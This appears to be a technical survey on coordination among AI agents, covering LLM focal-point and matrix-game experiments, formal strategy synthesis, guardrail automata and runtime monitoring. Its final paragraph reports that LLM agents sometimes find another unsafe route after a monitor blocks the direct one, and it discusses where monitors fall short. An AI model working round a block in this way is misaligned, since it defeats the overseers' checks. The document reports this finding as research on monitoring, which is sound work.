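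The main experiment gives language models 28 multiple-choice questions from a study by Bardsley and colleagues (2010), who put 14 of them to people in Amsterdam and the other 14 to people in Nottingham. In the three versions of the task, participants pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or try to choose the same option as a partner. Each model answers every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders. The main analysis uses seven models: three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, two versions of Qwen with 72 billion, and two sizes of GPT-oss.

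The study measures success by the probability that two answers drawn from the results are the same. If n answers include mⱼ for option j, this is

Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Multiplying by the number of options gives an index on which random answers score about 1. With five options, perfect agreement scores 5. The averages for people and two families of models, without special instructions, were:

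| Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agree much more often when they are trying to match, while the models agree almost as often when they aren't trying to. Some of the models' agreement therefore comes from a shared habit that happens to help. In Nottingham, people did clearly better on the guessing and matching tasks than all seven models did when their answers were pooled. The researchers say that people there also outperformed models from a single family, which is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table.

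One such habit is choosing whatever comes first in the list. Suppose a question with five options is shown in three orders, each beginning with a different option, and a model always chooses the first. Two of its 90 answers, picked at random, would agree about a third of the time. This gives an index of 1.6, well above chance, even though the model has not shown that it can tell which option stands out. Two such models would fail to match whenever their lists began with different options. The researchers saw this habit in a question about Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida when guessing or matching, while the models tended to choose the first option.

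Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and still chose the first option. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league, while people tended to favour 2000.

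Instructions about what to look for had larger effects. When the researchers told the models to answer as people from the relevant city, the matching index in Amsterdam rose to 2.59 for Llama and 2.80 for Qwen, and in Nottingham to 2.66 and 2.31 respectively. On a question about times of the week, nearly all the answers became "Saturday night", and two answers agreed about 95% of the time. This instruction didn't help with the Florida question, but telling models to choose the option most unlike the others did help. They then nearly always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Their index of 2.86 almost equalled the people's 2.88, but a model that chooses Ontario won't match a person who chooses Florida.

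So two groups can each coordinate well and still fail to coordinate with each other. When the researchers mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the index on the matching task was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Some pairs in the mixture were two people or two models, so pairs of one person and one model probably did even worse.

The study also includes a partly competitive game in which two players assign each disk on a board to one of themselves. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Based on recorded choices from 93 students, two people earned a combined 51.5 points over ten boards. When GPT-oss-120B replaced one person, the total rose to about 60.6. A simple rule that assigns each disk to the nearer player did better, with 65.6. If a designer can give the agents such a rule,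 they may not need to reason about each other.

In its search-and-rescue test, models predict where searchers found a missing hiker in 65 real incidents, and the hikers were not trying to match the models' guesses. Advice to look for prominent features of the terrain reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. Such a focal point helps only if the hiker went there, and in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker was found near a prominent feature, the error fell from 2,580 metres to 2,410.

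### Copies of one language model

Sinishaw and colleagues test copies of the same model, each told that its partners run the same model. The copies act once, at the same time, without messages or shared memory. The study covers 13 models: Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which run on their developers' servers, and 11 smaller open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The two-player games have between 2 and 10 actions. Each copy sees the payoffs, is told to maximise its own reward, and gives a probability for every action. The researchers ran each of these games 12 to 30 times and each larger team game 8 or 9 times, for about 53,000 plays in total.

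The baseline is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone. If a game has several in which all players act alike, the researchers take the one with the lowest total payoff. Suppose the players' average payoff is a, the baseline is N, and the best and worst joint outcomes pay O and W. The score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a ≥ N, and (a − N)/(N − W) otherwise.

A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 equals the baseline and −1 is the worst. Scores are relative to the baseline, so they differ from success rates. For example, if two players each choose one of two buttons and get a reward of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the baseline is tossing coins, which gives an average reward of 0.5. A score of 0.5 then means that they match 75% of the time. If the game instead rewards choosing different buttons, a score of −0.5 means that they differ only 25% of the time.

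Gemini reached 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. The open-weight models depended much more on the game:

| Game | What makes it difficult | Scores of the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| coordination | both gain by choosing the same action | generally positive |
| stag hunt | cooperating pays most but is risky | Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B reached 0.7 to 0.9 |
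| public goods | contributing helps both but costs the contributor | the same two models reached 0.7 to 0.9 |
| prisoner's dilemma | each does better by not cooperating | mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| chicken | each wants to hold firm, but it is disastrous if both do | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
| battle of the sexes | both want to match, but on different actions | some strongly negative, including −0.88 for Gemma 4 e4B |
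| anti-coordination | both gain by choosing different actions | several below −0.5 |

Success depended more on whether the copies had to act alike than on model size or the number of actions, neither of which had a clear effect. Gemini's average, for example, stayed between 0.77 and 1.00 as the number of actions rose from two to ten. Reasoning in the same way helped copies that had to act alike. In anti-coordination, it led them to the same action, and several models did worse than coin flips. In the battle of the sexes, "choose what I prefer" is the same reasoning for both copies but leads them to different actions because their preferences differ.

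Copies of a model in identical situations can't score as high in anti-coordination as the hosted models did. If both copies choose independently among k actions with the same probabilities, they differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², which is at most 1 − 1/k. Uniform random choice reaches this maximum, and it is the baseline in a game that rewards only differing. Something must therefore have distinguished the copies. The paper's discussion says that they had no player number to break the tie, but its description of the method says that the researchers queried them as Players 1 and 2. A rule such as "player 1 takes the first action" would explain the scores. A designer who wants copies to take different roles should therefore give them labels.

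A model that coordinates well with one copy of itself may fail with three. Results were much worse in games with four to six agents in two teams, though these cover only the open-weight models because the researchers left out the two hosted ones due to cost. With two actions per agent, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.59 in a game where both teams had to reach a target number, and 0.51 in a game about sharing a congested resource. In the team version of the coordination game, the best score was 0.13, and eight of the eleven models fell below the baseline. With three actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.21 and 0.24 in the target game, and nearly all other scores were close to zero or negative.

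### Different lists and repeated rounds

Sinishaw and colleagues rotate the order of the action labels between plays to control for models that favour the first option. They call the spread of scores across rotations *label bias*, but report no values for it. Rotation shows whether a model's score depends on which action comes first, but two copies that always choose the first action still match every time if both see the same rotated list. To test whether the copies can match without relying on the order, the researchers would have to show each one a different order. In practice, two agents that retrieve the same options from different databases may well receive them in different orders.

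A single round also leaves out what agents might learn from a mismatch. Suppose two robots in the matching game see each other's press after every round. If each picks a colour by coin toss until they match and then keeps that colour, the chance that they fail to match within ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. But if each copies the other's last press after a mismatch, they swap colours forever. A designer can't tell from a good first-round score which of these will happen, and a poor score may not matter if the agents recover quickly.

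If three identical agents pick among three roles at random, each attempt has a 6/27 chance of filling every role, so they need 4.5 rounds on average if they all draw again after every failure. If agents instead keep a role that nobody else picked, the rest have fewer roles to fill. This method requires agents to see who picked what, and it doesn't help with a task that allows only one attempt, such as lifting a cup of acid.

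In the question-and-answer tests and the matrix games, neither partner has private information about the state of the world. The experiments therefore don't cover teams like the robots in the original lamp game, where one agent sees the colour and the other has to interpret the first agent's actions. Such agents would have to settle on a code as well as an action, and the designer would still need to check their choices while they run, even if their average score were high.

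## Checking agents that choose their own strategies

Agents that choose their own strategies need checking because nobody has proved that those strategies work together. A team that follows a computed joint strategy also needs checking, because the proof that the strategy works is about a model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof for a machine run by software covers the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

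### What a computed guarantee assumes

A guaranteed joint strategy is certain to work on real agents if four conditions hold:

- The model contains every outcome that can follow each joint action.
- Each agent carries out its strategy exactly.
- Each agent observes what the model says it will observe.
- The agents' rounds stay in step.

In the game with the cup of acid, "grab, squeeze, lift" always wins because the grip is always good after a joint squeeze. Suppose that a real squeeze can sometimes loosen a good grip. The designer has then left out a single transition:

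(good, (squeeze, squeeze), bad)

Nature can now give the robots a good grip, loosen it when they squeeze, and let them spill the acid when they lift. No other joint strategy is guaranteed to win either, because robot 1 has to lift at some step without seeing the grip, and the grip may be bad at every step.

The other conditions are just as easy to break. If robot 1 starts one step late, robot 0 lifts while robot 1 is still squeezing. A faulty grip sensor doesn't affect the timetable, which doesn't use sensor readings, but it can break the knowledge-based strategy. If robot 0's sensor reads "bad" after the joint squeeze, no state in the model fits, so robot 0's knowledge state is empty and its strategy specifies no action.

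An empty knowledge state proves that the model or the sensors are wrong, because if both were right, the set would always contain the true state. ModelPlex, which *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies to moving robots, checks for such errors systematically. It derives a monitor from the verified model, and the monitor periodically checks whether the latest change in the measurements is consistent with the model. If it isn't, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how this check extends the proof. The proof covers every state the model can reach from a safe start, and a passed check shows that the model allows the latest step.

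A fail-safe action for one robot may not protect a team. If the grip loosens, robot 0 notices before either robot lifts, but robot 1 doesn't notice and is about to lift. The acid then spills whether robot 0 lifts or squeezes. The designer would have to give the team a joint fail-safe, such as an alarm that robot 1 can hear and a way for both robots to put the cup down.

Designers can also allow for errors in the model's probabilities. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) studies finite-memory strategies that still meet their requirement when every transition probability is off by up to ε. In the paper's example, two companies share a river. If only one treats its wastewater, water of normal quality improves or worsens with probability 0.5 each. With ε = 0.05, the companies' strategies must work for every probability of improvement from 0.45 to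 0.55. The designer has to choose ε, and the guarantee may not hold if the errors are larger.

### Describing what each agent may do

*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) says that computing a joint strategy involves "very strong assumptions", namely that the players cooperate fully and strictly follow their strategies. These assumptions are unrealistic for agents that make their own decisions, such as those based on machine learning.

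Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, replace the single prescribed strategy with a set of permitted ones. They imagine a manager who gives each agent a task and some information about the others, but knows that an agent may pursue a slightly different goal. For each agent, the manager writes a specification in one of two forms:

- Enforceᵥ(φ) is the set of strategies with which agent v achieves the goal φ whatever the other agents do.
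- Enforceᵥ(φ, Θ) is the set of strategies with which agent v achieves φ as long as every other agent chooses from the set that Θ assigns to it.

The goals are LTL formulas. The assumptions in Θ can be wrong. They have the same form as the specifications, so they can include an agent's assumptions about its teammates' assumptions.

The manager then has to check that every permitted combination of strategies meets an overall objective. An agent may have infinitely many permitted strategies, so a program can't try them one by one. Aminof and colleagues check plays instead. For each agent, the program builds an automaton that accepts the plays some permitted strategy could produce. If all the automata accept a play, some permitted combination produces it. The objective is therefore guaranteed exactly when no such play violates it.

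### A worked case with two buttons

Suppose two robots each press a red or a green button in every round. They press at the same time and see all past presses. The overall objective is that their presses always match.

Robot 2 can't enforce this without an assumption, because robot 1 may press either button. The manager therefore writes these specifications:

- Robot 1: Enforce₁(always press red)
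- Robot 2: Enforce₂(always match, Θ), where Θ assigns robot 1 the set Enforce₁(always press red)

Robot 2 still has infinitely many permitted strategies, since it may do anything once robot 1 has pressed green. But in every permitted combination of strategies, both robots always press red, so the verification succeeds.

If robot 2 instead assumes that robot 1 always presses green, both robots can follow their specifications and still press different buttons in the first round. The mistake is a mismatch between the manager's specifications, and the verification finds it before the robots start.

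The order of moves also matters. If robot 1 presses first in each round and robot 2 sees the press, robot 2 needs no assumption because it can copy robot 1.

Aminof and colleagues don't allow circular specifications, in which each robot's permitted strategies depend on the other's. The button game shows why these are awkward. Suppose each robot must match the other, assuming the other is doing the same. A program that starts by permitting every strategy finds none that always matches, so it permits none. Then neither robot has a permitted strategy that the other could fail to match, so every strategy qualifies again, and the program alternates between "all" and "none" forever. The specifications do have solutions, including "both press red" and "both press green", but the robots again need a way to agree on one.

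### Finding the agent that broke its specification

While the agents run, a *guardrail automaton* for each agent reads the history round by round. It raises an alarm at the first history that none of the agent's permitted strategies could have produced. The agent's latest move is then the cause, because some permitted strategy still fitted the history before that move. With the original specifications, the first round can go as follows:

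| Robot 1 presses | Robot 2 presses | Which robot broke its specification |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | neither |
| red | green | robot 2 |
| green | red | robot 1 |
| green | green | both |

When robot 1 presses green and robot 2 presses red, robot 2 isn't responsible for the mismatch because its assumption about robot 1 was false. When both press green, they match, but both have broken their specifications. The joint result alone therefore doesn't show whether a particular agent met its specification.

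Some violations never trigger an alarm. For example, if robot 1 has to press green eventually, no finite history can show that it never will. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a system that enforces rules on AI agents, cites Schneider's result that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The manager can avoid this problem by adding a deadline, such as "press green within ten rounds".

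*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to travel expenses. A traveller marks a claim as customer-facing or internal and wants it approved. The traveller assumes that the expense handler approves well-documented customer-facing claims and returns the others for resubmission, and that the manager denies all internal claims. The paper concludes that the traveller can guarantee approval by always choosing "customer-facing". But the environment determines whether the documents are good, and the specification allows them to be bad after every resubmission. The claim could then go back and forth forever, so the guarantee also requires assuming that the documents will eventually be good.

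If an agent has no strategy that guarantees its goal, De Giacomo and colleagues permit its *best-effort* strategies instead. These are the strategies left after the agent discards any that another strategy beats, much as in the test for joint ability. At least one best-effort strategy always exists, but the team can fail even when every agent follows one.

### The cost, and the need to see everything

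Aminof and colleagues prove that three problems are 2EXPTIME-complete: deciding whether an agent has a permitted strategy, verifying all permitted combinations, and deciding whether a history breaks a specification. Computing a strategy or a guardrail automaton also takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. A function such as 2^(2ⁿ) grows from about 4 billion at n = 5 to 18 quintillion at n = 6, so specifications need to be short. The classical problem of synthesising a strategy for one agent against its environment is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so nested assumptions don't raise the complexity class. This analysis treats the number of agents as fixed.

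Most of the computation happens before the agents start. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, a finished guardrail reads the history in a single pass, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

In both frameworks, an agent's strategy depends on the full history of everyone's moves, so neither covers partial observation. This is also why the problems are decidable, whereas synthesis for agents that observe different things is undecidable in general.

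Only some of the framework's answers still hold for a team with partial observation. The framework lets a strategy use the whole history, so in the original lamp game it would count "copy the lamp" as a strategy for robot 2, which can't see the lamp. Even if a permitted strategy exists, the robot may therefore be unable to follow it. A successful verification still holds if the agents' real strategies are in the permitted sets, because a strategy that uses only part of the history is a special case of one that may use all of it. Blame becomes less fair, because a guardrail can assign robot 2 responsibility for a wrong press it couldn't avoid.

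### Teams without a common clock

The subset construction described so far assumes that all agents act in rounds. *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* (Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to agents that act at their own pace. Each agent sees only its local state, and events happen one at a time. Some events involve a single agent, while a shared event happens only if every agent involved allows it.

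Without a clock, an agent can't tell how long its local state has stayed the same, so its choice can't depend on that duration. This rules out the simple solution to the game where robot 0 has to turn a cup before both robots lift it. Robot 1 can't wait one more step because it doesn't know when robot 0 has finished.

The construction has to allow for everything that may have happened unseen. If an agent in knowledge state S allows a set of events E, its next knowledge state is

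S′ = Close(Post(S, E)) ∩ o,

where o is the set of states that fit its new observation, and Close adds every state the system could reach through events the agent doesn't see. In the paper's voting example, a voter can show a coercer a receipt and later vote again in private. After seeing a receipt for candidate a, the coercer must therefore consider it possible that the voter has since voted for b.

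Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues prove that if a team has a winning memoryless joint strategy in the expanded game, it has a winning finite-memory joint strategy in the original. The theorem holds for every LTL goal, even when the team faces opponents, whereas the transfer theorems for agents with a common clock covered only reachability and safety. But it doesn't establish the converse, so failing to find a winning memoryless strategy in the expanded game doesn't prove that the team has no winning strategy in the original.

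A separate method in the same paper preserves negative answers too. If ten agents each perform one private event, the events can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Most of these orders usually make no difference to the goal, so the method builds a smaller model without the irrelevant ones. A team with perfect recall can achieve the same goals in the smaller model as in the full one, as long as the goals don't refer to "the next step".

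If the designer models "lift" as a shared event, neither robot in the model can lift alone, so they cannot spill the acid by lifting at different times. The designer may assume this only if the hardware prevents either robot from lifting alone.

Checking a run is also harder without a common clock, because the order of events on different machines may be unclear. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) presents an algorithm for agents whose clocks drift apart. The algorithm returns every global moment that could satisfy the specification, which helps engineers debug systems such as fleets of drones.

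### Proofs, run-time checks and tests

A guardrail needs a complete record of the agents' moves, but reports can get lost. Suppose a rule forbids two robots from being in a corridor together, and a monitor receives a report that robot 1 has entered but nothing from robot 2. Either robot 2 stayed out, or it entered and its report was lost. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so a verdict of "violation" or "no violation" could be wrong.

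Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues generalise this argument in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026). If an adversary can suppress reports, a monitor that must answer by a deadline can avoid false verdicts only if it may also answer "unknown". Numbering the reports reveals some losses. For example, if reports 7 and 9 arrive, report 8 is missing. Each robot can also regularly send the number of its latest report, which reveals whether that report was lost. If a robot goes completely silent, the monitor needs a time limit after which it treats the robot as unavailable. In fault tests on a robot swarm planned by a language model, this protocol never gave a false all-clear, while a simpler coordinator gave three.

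Proofs, run-time checks and tests answer different questions:

| Method | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| proof | every play in the model meets the objective | anything the model leaves out |
| run-time check with complete evidence | this run has not broken the specification so far | later violations, and those that no finite history reveals |
| repeated testing | failures are probably rare under the tested conditions | rare failures, and conditions that the tests did not include |

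In the earlier example, if half of all first grips are good and one squeeze in 1,000 loosens a good grip, the robots spill the acid once in 2,000 attempts, even though the designer has a correct proof, based on the faulty model, that they never will. Testing can reveal the mistake because it doesn't depend on the model, but the designer would need about 6,000 attempts without a spill to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000. Robot 0's sensor would detect the first loosened grip, but without a joint fail-safe the team would still spill the acid.

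Agents based on language models often cannot be verified by proof. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, considers verifying a whole system that contains a large language model currently impractical, and treats run-time verification as a complement to proof, not a replacement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that run-time monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvements, but that their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. It also reports that agents sometimes find another unsafe route after a monitor blocks the direct one. Blocking individual actions therefore does not ensure that a team meets its overall objective.
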